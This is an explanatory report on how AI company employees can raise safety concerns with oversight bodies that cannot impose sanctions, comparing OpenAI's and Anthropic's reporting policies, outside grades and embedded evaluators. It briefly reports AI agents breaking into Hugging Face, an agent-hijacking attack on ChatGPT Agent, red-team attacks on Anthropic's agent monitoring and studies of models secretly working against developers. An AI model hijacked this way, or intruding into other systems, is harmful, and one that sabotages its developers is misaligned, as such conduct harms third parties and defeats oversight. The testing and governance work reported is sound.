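# Reporting AI safety concerns to oversight bodies that cannot impose sanctions

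## What an oversight body without sanctions can and cannot do

Companies that build advanced AI systems employ people to look for dangers in them, and some of these employees come to think the company is handling a danger badly. They can raise the concern inside the company, take it to an outside organisation or a government office, or go public. Several of the bodies now open to them cannot punish anyone. Government testing institutes, advisory committees, ombudsmen and outside evaluators who work inside AI laboratories can listen to a concern, investigate it, recommend a change and sometimes publish their findings. They cannot fine the company, stop the project or reinstate a dismissed employee.

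Suppose a researcher believes her company is training a model unsafely. The monitoring meant to catch the model misbehaving has gaps, but the training run continues. No law clearly forbids this, her manager thinks she is exaggerating, and the only body willing to hear her can do nothing but write a report. Whether she should go to it depends on what a report can achieve and on what the body can do for her if the company retaliates. Retaliation means any harm someone suffers for reporting, including dismissal, exclusion from projects, legal threats and, for outsiders such as independent researchers, loss of access to the company's models.

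### A scale of powers

The weakest oversight bodies can only receive reports. Stronger ones can demand documents, so they don't have to take the researcher's word or the company's. Some can also investigate by interviewing people and testing the claim, then recommend a change, publish their findings, or refer the case to an enforcer. An enforcer has binding powers, which may include ordering the company to halt the training run, fining it, or ordering it to reinstate the researcher if she has lost her job. These three powers are sanctions, and a body that has none of them is a reporting-only body, however thorough its investigations.

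This order is approximate. Some ombudsmen can compel documents but still only recommend, while an evaluator who works at a company by invitation may be free to publish but have no right to see any files. The power to demand documents also matters more to someone reporting a concern than its low place on the scale suggests. Without it, an investigator depends on what the company hands over and what employees are willing to say, so employees carry more of the risk.

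Today's main recipients of AI safety concerns sat at these points on the scale in November 2026:

| Recipient | Can it demand documents? | Strongest power | Reporting-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | Depends on the company | Bringing the concern to company leaders | Yes, though the leaders can act |
| Board safety committee (OpenAI) | Oversees the company's safety processes | Halting a release | No |
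| Embedded evaluator | No, access rests on a contract | Publishing, within the contract's limits | Yes |
| Government AI institute (US, UK) | No, access is voluntary | Testing models and recommending fixes | Yes |
| State attorney general (California) | Yes, by subpoena | Suing for court orders and penalties | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Enforcing the EU's AI Act, including by fines | No |

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, now sets a minimum for the hotline. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, large developers must let risk staff report anonymously inside the company and must send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation. The company decides who answers the hotline. OpenAI's channel runs through its legal team, and the same lawyers would also represent the company in a dispute. Transformer's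 *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out this conflict of interest.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as a reporting-only body but no longer is one. When the board formed it in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said it would make recommendations to the full board. That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would share the board's authority to delay a release. In the memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) during its restructuring, OpenAI promised the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions. Delaware News (2025), the state's official news service, described a power to halt releases even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had delayed releases, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the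 restructuring. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, raises doubts about whether the committee's four members have the will to use their powers. The right to approve safety decisions also may not cover a decision to dismiss a researcher who reports a concern.

Embedded evaluators are people from an outside organisation who work inside an AI company to assess its risks (OpenAI calls them assessors). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now work this way at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and can publish without a company veto, subject to narrow redactions. OpenAI's terms are tighter, and in many cases the company chooses which staff its assessors may speak to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*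 (2026) criticised this restriction. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices. A complaint that it had not followed them might therefore reach an assessor with no mandate to pursue it.

Government institutes also depend on AI companies' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under voluntary agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar terms in May 2026 (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A presidential order in June 2026 left federal review voluntary, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A draft federal bill would write CAISI into law and have it develop guidelines and standards, which would also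 be voluntary (Mondaq, *Congress Takes Aim At AI*).

An oversight body without sanctions can still find technical hazards when a company gives it access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. This case is not evidence about employees' complaints, because the testers were examining a product and did not need anyone inside the company to take a risk.

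California's Attorney General has stronger powers and has used them against OpenAI. His office served the company with an investigative subpoena in October 2026 and sued it on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state also wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each proven violation. Even an enforcer with these powers has to persuade a court, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out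 for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who wrote it but tells nobody else, while an anonymous report hides the writer's identity even from the recipient. Confidentiality lets an investigator ask follow-up questions and judge whether the person was in a position to know, but it leaves a name in somebody's records. Anonymity keeps the name out of those records, but an investigator can't ask follow-up questions if the report is an unsigned letter.

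Software can ease that trade-off. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, runs a secure inbox through which anonymous reporters can answer questions and follow their case (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Only people with a professional connection to a provider may use it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Everyone else has to use a separate complaints form, which requires a name and contact details. An independent researcher with no tie to the company can therefore complain to the AI Office, but not anonymously.

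### Three ways to protect a reporter without sanctions

A reporting-only body can try to hide who the reporter is, but how well this works depends on how many people could have written the report. If five researchers have seen the gaps in the monitoring, the employer has a one-in-five chance of guessing right, and a better chance if it remembers who objected in meetings. Reporters have usually raised the problem internally first. Among people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting misconduct, three-quarters had first tried to settle the matter internally, according to figures in the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), an appeal to the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Award recipients are an unusual group, since their reports succeeded, but the figure suggests that an outside body may be unable to keep a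 researcher's identity secret, because her manager may already know she raised the concern.

Publicity is another form of protection. If a body can announce that a company punished someone for talking to it, the company risks damage to its reputation, its recruitment and its relations with legislators. Public pressure has changed AI companies' behavior before. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 after a damaging row over its non-disclosure agreements, without being fined or ordered to do so. But publicity conflicts with confidentiality, because the public can hardly judge a case of retaliation without learning something about the person involved. It also protects poorly against small harms, such as being left off a project, because they cause little public outcry. *Call on AI Companies* quotes an insider who said to expect "subtle, indirect consequences rather than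 overt retaliation like termination".

Even when a company dismisses an employee outright, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was retaliating. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, they said the company was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outsiders, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A body with no right to see the company's evidence cannot settle such a dispute.

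The remaining option is to refer the case to an authority with enforcement power. Publication can serve as an informal referral. Outside researchers, two of them from METR, published their findings on the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026. The Attorney General's subpoena followed in October and the lawsuit in November, although nothing in the public record establishes that the findings prompted either. Referral does more to address the hazard than to protect the reporter's job. None of the remedies California requested concerns an employee's position. The reporter may be better off going to the Attorney General herself, since SB 53 protects certain employees who do. Telling her this before she discloses anything may be the most useful thing a reporting-only body can do for her.

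### Why AI concerns are hard to protect

Whistleblower laws were mostly written to protect people who report violations, but much of what AI employees fear is lawful. In 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative warned that an employee who reported a company for breaking its own scaling policy would have no protection unless the company's internal policy provided it. A scaling policy is a company's public promise about the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. SB 53 has since closed part of that gap. Kodama and Chen explain that the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe, even if no rule is broken.

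The researcher in the example could still fall outside it if the company never promised the monitoring she thinks is missing and she cannot yet call the danger specific. A federal bill would protect reports about a company's failure to respond to dangers as well as reports about violations of law, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

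Because few people know the facts, a report is harder to investigate as well as harder to keep secret. An inspector can find traces of a leaking pipe from outside the site, but gaps in the monitoring of an unreleased model may be visible only to the team that runs it. An evaluator would then need either the company's records or a second employee willing to talk to confirm the researcher's account.

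A reporting-only body can perhaps make retaliation less likely, but it cannot compensate an employee afterwards for the money she loses, which at an AI company can be a very large sum. Most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and dismissal can cost them lucrative future payouts, as Transformer noted. Equity has been a source of pressure before. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said the company had removed the clauses that let it revoke stock options it had already granted. That change does not protect what an employee would have earned by staying.

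### Whether such a body helps or endangers the people who use it

Critics argue that a body without sanctions encourages people to take risks it cannot protect them from. An employee who would otherwise have seen a lawyer first, or kept quiet, may report because an official channel that promises confidentiality seems safe, then find that nobody can help her once the company identifies her.

The European Commission opened its AI whistleblower channel in November 2025, although legal protection for its users was due only in August 2026. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged the gap and stressed the channel's encryption. Karl Koch, the founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, argued that existing EU rules on product safety might already cover some reports. The Commission's gap was due to close after about eight months, but a reporting-only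 body has the same gap for as long as it exists, unless a statute protects the people who go to it.

Defenders reply that people speak more freely to a body that cannot punish. The researcher may not want a regulator to shut down her colleagues' project, and she may not be sure that she is right. A report to an enforcer can start a process she cannot stop. She risks less by talking to an on-site evaluator, so she may do it earlier and on weaker evidence, while the problem is still easy to fix. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

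Companies, too, have given CAISI access to unreleased models without being legally required to. That lends the argument some support, but a company's willingness to share a model is weak evidence that its employees feel free to talk. Companies also fear what a body might publish, not just fines. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open only as the talks went on. If publication alone can hurt a company, the company has a motive to find out who talked, even if the body that published cannot punish it.

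How much employees will tell such a body therefore depends largely on what they fear. The researcher will tell it more if she mainly fears bringing a penalty on her team, but its lack of sanctions won't reassure her if she fears for her own job, because her employer has the same power over her either way. The insiders quoted in *Call on AI Companies* talked about their own working lives, which favours the critics, but a campaign group selected these few remarks.

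## What company policies promise to employees who report

A researcher who has found gaps in her company's monitoring can start with the company's policy on raising concerns. OpenAI's policy is online, and Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have released only fragments, so outsiders know their policies mainly from codes of conduct and from what the companies choose to tell people who ask.

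### OpenAI's policy

In December 2025, Transformer criticized OpenAI's three-page 2024 policy for having the company's lawyers run the reporting channel. OpenAI has since replaced it with the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a 13-page document dated 12 January that puts the company's Compliance team in charge. Anyone who works for OpenAI or provides services to it may report, including interns and contractors. Former employees, job applicants and shareholders appear only in an appendix for the European Union, where a directive on whistleblowers protects them. The policy does not cover independent researchers who have no contract with OpenAI.

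OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. On this point the company promises more than most whistleblower laws provide. Its examples of safety concerns include weaknesses in monitoring, so the researcher's complaint would qualify.

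OpenAI investigates misconduct reports that credibly allege a breach. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning it. It then gathers documents, interviews the people involved and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may ask the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing the file whether anyone has retaliated against her.

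OpenAI reviews safety concerns, but says these reviews are not formal investigations. Compliance and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. If they think so, they can close the matter as a business or policy decision. Otherwise they can pass it to senior leaders, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for these steps, though Compliance promises to tell the reporter when the review is over.

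The researcher's report could therefore be right about the monitoring and still change nothing if the proper executives knew about the gaps and accepted them. She would get the fuller procedure if someone had intentionally broken a safety policy, because OpenAI counts that as misconduct, but intent is hard to show from her position.

An employee can report anonymously, by voice or in writing, through OpenAI's Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. The team can exchange messages with her without learning who she is, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify her. If she gives her name, the company promises to share it only with people who need to know it, but the promise to ask for her consent first appears only in the EU appendix. OpenAI also encourages staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of research and product work before escalating them. Those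 discussions make a later anonymous report easier to trace.

OpenAI defines retaliation broadly, to include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. People who retaliate face discipline, up to dismissal. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wanted to punish a critic would presumably describe the punishment in those terms. OpenAI itself would then decide whether that description was true.

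The company also promises that staff may go to an outside authority without telling it first. It names only government bodies: Congress, several federal agencies and the California Attorney General. The policy's general wording covers agencies that enforce laws or have legal authority to receive reports. That excludes nonprofit evaluators such as METR, even though an employee might prefer to report to a body that cannot impose sanctions. It is less clear whether the wording covers CAISI, because CAISI enforces nothing. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, among its examples of misconduct.

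OpenAI's policy gives employees no separate route for reporting a senior executive. The people handling a case decide whether to notify the board's Audit Committee of serious misconduct allegations.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has published rules only for reports about whether it is following its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's initial analysis, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the company had not released the policies that cover other misconduct. Under the policy as published then, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting system.

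The current commitments are stronger on this point. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, staff can take a concern to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to him. When a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly and document its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may then also tell the public, but it does not promise to.

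An employee has good reason to want to report to someone other than the officer. He approves decisions to develop and release models, interprets the policy, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. If she reports to him that he has read a safeguard too loosely, he would have to overrule himself to agree with her.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as non-compliance. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it described the goals in its new safety roadmaps as public targets, not hard commitments. One goal is to log all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the logs for problems. If the researcher worked at Anthropic and the logging had gaps, she could cite this goal, but the company could answer that it had missed a target without breaking the policy. Her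 worry would more easily qualify as a legitimate concern at OpenAI, but she would have a stronger case for an investigation at Anthropic if she could name the commitment it had broken.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses in ways that discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Any such clause must leave people free to reveal that it exists. OpenAI faced a controversy in 2024 over restrictive agreements with its staff.

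Outsiders have separate routes. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for security flaws, paid bug-hunting programmes and an address for users who find unsafe model behavior. These routes suit someone who has broken a product's safeguard much better than someone with evidence that Anthropic has ignored its own rules. AIWI thought the non-compliance policy might also cover research partners and evaluation organisations, but said the extent of that coverage still had to be clarified.

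### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed

For the other laboratories, the best public record comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which collected what eight companies had disclosed by November 2025. Google's public code of conduct describes several ways for employees and contractors to raise concerns and forbids retaliation against them, but the more detailed policies behind it are internal. Meta's code refers to a whistleblower and complaint policy that the institute could not find. xAI has said only that its employees are protected when they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

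The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a questionnaire and published their answers. Google DeepMind described its policy in far more detail than its public documents do. It said the policy covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken, that staff can report to a board member or a dedicated ethics officer, and that they can escalate to regulators if the company misses its deadlines. xAI described a narrower policy, which covers only violations of law and lets employees report to managers, the legal department, HR and government authorities. Asked which forms of retaliation it explicitly prohibits, xAI ticked "none of the above". Its policy would not cover the researcher's concern, because the researcher's company has broken no clear law.

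### How outsiders graded the policies

The Future of Life Institute gave the three best-known laboratories nearly equal scores. It marked each company out of ten on about thirty criteria in five groups, and weighted the groups equally in the overall score.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
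| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Alibaba scored 0.5, and the two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored zero.

The ranking at the top means little, both because the gaps are so small and because it relies heavily on companies' own answers. Anthropic had no public policy at the time, so its full marks for protections must come largely from those answers, and the same applies to Google's first place. Meta does not appear in the published survey answers, so its low score may partly reflect how little it disclosed.

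One of OpenAI's scores looks wrong. The institute gave it ten out of ten for protecting employees who responsibly go to the media after other channels fail. OpenAI had ticked the box for full protection of external disclosure, but its note beside the answer mentioned only government agencies. The 2026 policy is no better on this point outside the EU. According to its appendix, the law in the EU may protect public disclosure in limited cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

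The low scores are more informative than the high ones, since companies had an incentive to claim credit where they could. No company got a point for letting reporters appeal, protecting the people who handle reports, or monitoring for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation. The institute did not accept every claim. Google DeepMind said it acknowledged reports within seven days and gave a final outcome within 90 days, but it received zero for the first claim and two for the second.

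These grades predate both Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision. OpenAI would probably score somewhat higher now because of its deadlines, although its check for retaliation after about a month still falls well short of a year. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new text at least partly met eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it called critical. AIWI praised the new deadlines but did not mention that they apply to misconduct and not to safety concerns. It noted that the policy omits several things California's SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the reporter and a separate procedure when senior leaders are involved. OpenAI may do these things in practice, but an employee would not learn that from the policy.

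AIWI also runs the Publish Your Policies campaign, which it launched in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories. The campaign rates companies on how much they disclose, so a company can score well by publishing a bad policy. At Level 0, outsiders know only that a policy exists. Level 1 requires a company to publish the full text, including how investigations work and whether employees could enforce its promises. Level 2 requires it to publish evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of reporters who later left. In June 2026 the table in AIWI's *AI Companies* covered six laboratories (these five and the French company Mistral). Only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and none had reached Level 2.

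AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. Meta and Alphabet did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their policies.

### Recipients who answer to management

In all these channels, the people who receive a report work for the people who might punish the employee for making it. After a misconduct investigation at OpenAI, for example, the investigator discusses the findings with HR and others, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI does not explain whom the Compliance team reports to, and AIWI found the team's independence from Legal, HR and the executives unclear.

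All four companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question on independence said their investigators can open a case against senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. The question was multiple choice, and this was the best answer available. Executives may still be able to influence an investigator's pay or promotion.

The conflict of interest is greatest where lawyers receive the reports. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, a US advocacy group, which advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department. xAI says its legal department is one of the recipients of reports. OpenAI's move to Compliance reduces the conflict but does not remove it, since Security Legal can still lead misconduct investigations. AIWI adds that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions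 of a report, which could keep those discussions out of a later retaliation lawsuit.

A board committee is a better recipient, because directors can overrule executives. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reported that in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to report to their boards and to regulators. They have only partly got it. Anthropic guarantees that a board member will receive a report only when it is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Otherwise, the board hears about reports each quarter. OpenAI told the institute in 2025 that staff could report to a board member or committee, but its 2026 policy names neither among the people to approach. Concerns reach the Safety and Security Committee, the only recipient at OpenAI with clear power to halt a release, if Compliance sends them there.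 An employee who thinks Compliance wrongly closed her case has no right to appeal to the committee.

An employee also can't count on being able to enforce a promise against retaliation. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates legal rights only if it explicitly says so and the employment contract does not take them back, and at-will contracts typically leave management full discretion. Her protection then comes from statute, if one applies.

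AIWI supports its warning with research by Kohn and others, in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is more dangerous than other routes. Most people report internally first, so they would dominate the cases even if every route carried the same risk. And a company can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know has reported it. The figures do show that many people who used the internal route, as companies ask them to, say they suffered for it, but they don't show how likely that is.

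### The case for keeping reports inside

Companies have good reasons to want employees to report to them first. OpenAI argues that evaluating safety disputes takes a lot of context, which is hard to deny in the researcher's case. A colleague who knows the training run may see quickly whether the gaps in monitoring matter, and may be able to close them that week, while an outside body would have to start by asking for files. Koch, one of the companies' main critics on this subject, agrees that well-run internal channels catch problems early and stop small ones from growing. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study that linked more internal reports to fewer government fines and material lawsuits, though this link does not prove that the reports were the cause.

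Executives also fear that staff will hand over trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, as Transformer noted. The fear is reasonable, since evidence about an unreleased model often includes details a competitor would want. It justifies limits on what employees may take outside and who may see it. But it doesn't justify having internal reports go to someone who answers to the managers whose decision is in dispute, since a director can keep a secret as well as a compliance officer can. It is an even weaker reason to withhold the policy itself, because saying who receives complaints and how soon they reply reveals nothing about how to train a model.

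The argument for reporting internally first is strongest when managers don't know about the problem and would want to fix it. AIWI's advice to insiders also starts with whether this is the case. If senior managers already know about the gaps and have decided to accept them, they learn little from an internal report except who objects.

### Missing figures and the limits of a policy text

No major AI laboratory publishes figures on how its reporting channel performs, according to AIWI, and all eight companies scored zero on the Future of Life Institute's criterion for measuring it. Some companies in other industries do publish figures. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54% released statistics on whistleblowing cases. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, because a company may receive none either because it has no problems or because its staff don't trust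 the channel. Figures on what happened to employees after they reported would be more useful.

Anthropic has done the most to provide such evidence. In December 2025 it committed to monitoring its non-compliance channel, with internal and external reviews. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it kept the main procedural promises in its scaling policy. The reviewer could in principle check whether reports reached the board on time, but the review does not cover whether Anthropic then made the right safety decision.

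METR, an outside evaluator, also asked Anthropic directly whether any employee had blown the whistle about the company's sabotage risk report or the documents behind it. METR asked this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work. AIWI treats Anthropic's response as informal disclosure of how much staff use the channel. The answer could not replace regular figures because the question covered only one report and its sources, but the exchange shows that a body with no power to compel an answer can at least ask a company that wants its approval.

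Without figures, outsiders have to rely on what insiders tell them. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of AI companies and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting systems. It gives no exact number, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may be unusually wary of their employers. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the company's training on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, employees could not study the protections without drawing attention to themselves, and someone reading the policy would not have known this.

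OpenAI's 13-page policy was in force when the company dismissed the three safety researchers in 2026. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. The policy is consistent with both the company's account of the dismissals and the researchers', since it forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns and treats mishandling confidential information as misconduct.

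## What employees may tell outside evaluators working inside the laboratories

An employee who doesn't trust her company's own reporting channel may now have an outside evaluator working nearby. Anthropic and OpenAI present their embedded evaluators as a check on their safety claims, not as a channel for complaints. But evaluators need employees to explain what they are looking at, and an engineer who explains how a monitoring system works can also mention any gaps in it.

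### How evaluators came to talk to staff

Outside testers used to test models before release, mostly through external interfaces. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that many risks depend on how a company uses and governs its models internally, which a tester can't see from outside. By October 2025, METR had begun to look further. It reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and reported several new weaknesses, according to METR's list of publications, *Updates*.

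After the Hugging Face incident that summer, the companies promised much more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

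Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, though Clubic reports that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, while an embedded evaluator who finds a problem can tell the company and, if the contract allows it, the public. What an employee can achieve by talking to an evaluator therefore depends mostly on the contract's publication clauses.

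### The terms at Anthropic

The six METR staff at Anthropic have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of Anthropic's systems and the company's own. Because Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team, talking to METR is not suspicious in itself.

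Reuters lists the excluded subjects as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, meaning the internal design of the models. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, since the evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

Early coverage left some doubt about how strict these exclusions are. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* carried a first version of the Reuters story, in which Anthropic could redact these categories from METR's reports. In the later version, the categories were off limits to METR altogether. If Anthropic could only redact, an employee could explain an architectural danger in full, and METR could take it into account without publishing the details. The Wall Street Journal's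 *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* supports the stricter reading, because it reports that Anthropic told employees to share information except in categories that include architecture. Under that reading, an employee who feared that a new design would make a model's reasoning unreadable might have to leave out the main part of her concern. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said they had raised this fear inside their company.

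Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and it can redact only within categories set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing text. METR (2026) did something similar before the agreement, in its March review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It compared Anthropic's public version with the unredacted original and judged both the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them.

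Only METR has these rights for now. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An employee worried about biological safeguards might naturally turn to SecureBio, but Anthropic could stop it from publishing a finding that METR would have been free to publish.

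### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols, with separate parts on employee discussions and attestation, on dispute resolution and on publication. OpenAI wrote the protocols with input from the evaluators. It lists discussions with responsible researchers and engineers among the resources it can provide.

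Not every evaluator seems to get such discussions. In the descriptions Zvi quotes, OpenAI offers Apollo and Transluce access to researchers "who can provide context", but mentions no conversations with staff for METR or Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, likewise said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

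Apollo has given the fullest account of how employees' conversations with evaluators work. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to them, although Apollo can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that someone must keep a record of formal conversations and that Apollo's team works on OpenAI's equipment. If an employee not on the approved list approaches an evaluator, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on the list.

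Before Apollo can publish what an employee said, it must also either obtain an attestation, which is OpenAI's formal confirmation that the information is true, or establish the fact independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

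Those two motives can be hard to tell apart, so it matters who settles a disagreement. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, disputes about access or redactions go to a contact person at OpenAI, then to its executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go directly to the committee if the earlier steps fail. The committee is independent of management, but nobody outside OpenAI makes the final decision.

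The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who may talk | Staff in general, with the company's encouragement | Staff on OpenAI's approved list |
| Information the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, architecture | Anything OpenAI considers technically infeasible or unsafe to share, and intellectual property |
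| Publishing what an employee said | No attestation rule reported | Requires attestation or independent proof |
| Company's control over the report | Redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
| Evaluator's response | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain the effect of redactions and refused attestations |

### One concern at two laboratories

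Suppose the researcher who found gaps in the monitoring works at Anthropic and mentions them to one of the METR staff over lunch. At that point only METR's team needs to know that she spoke, and the team is walled off even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. Its members can then use their own access to examine the monitoring, so the finding rests on what they see rather than on her word. If the gaps are real, METR can publish the finding, and Anthropic can remove only details in the agreed categories.

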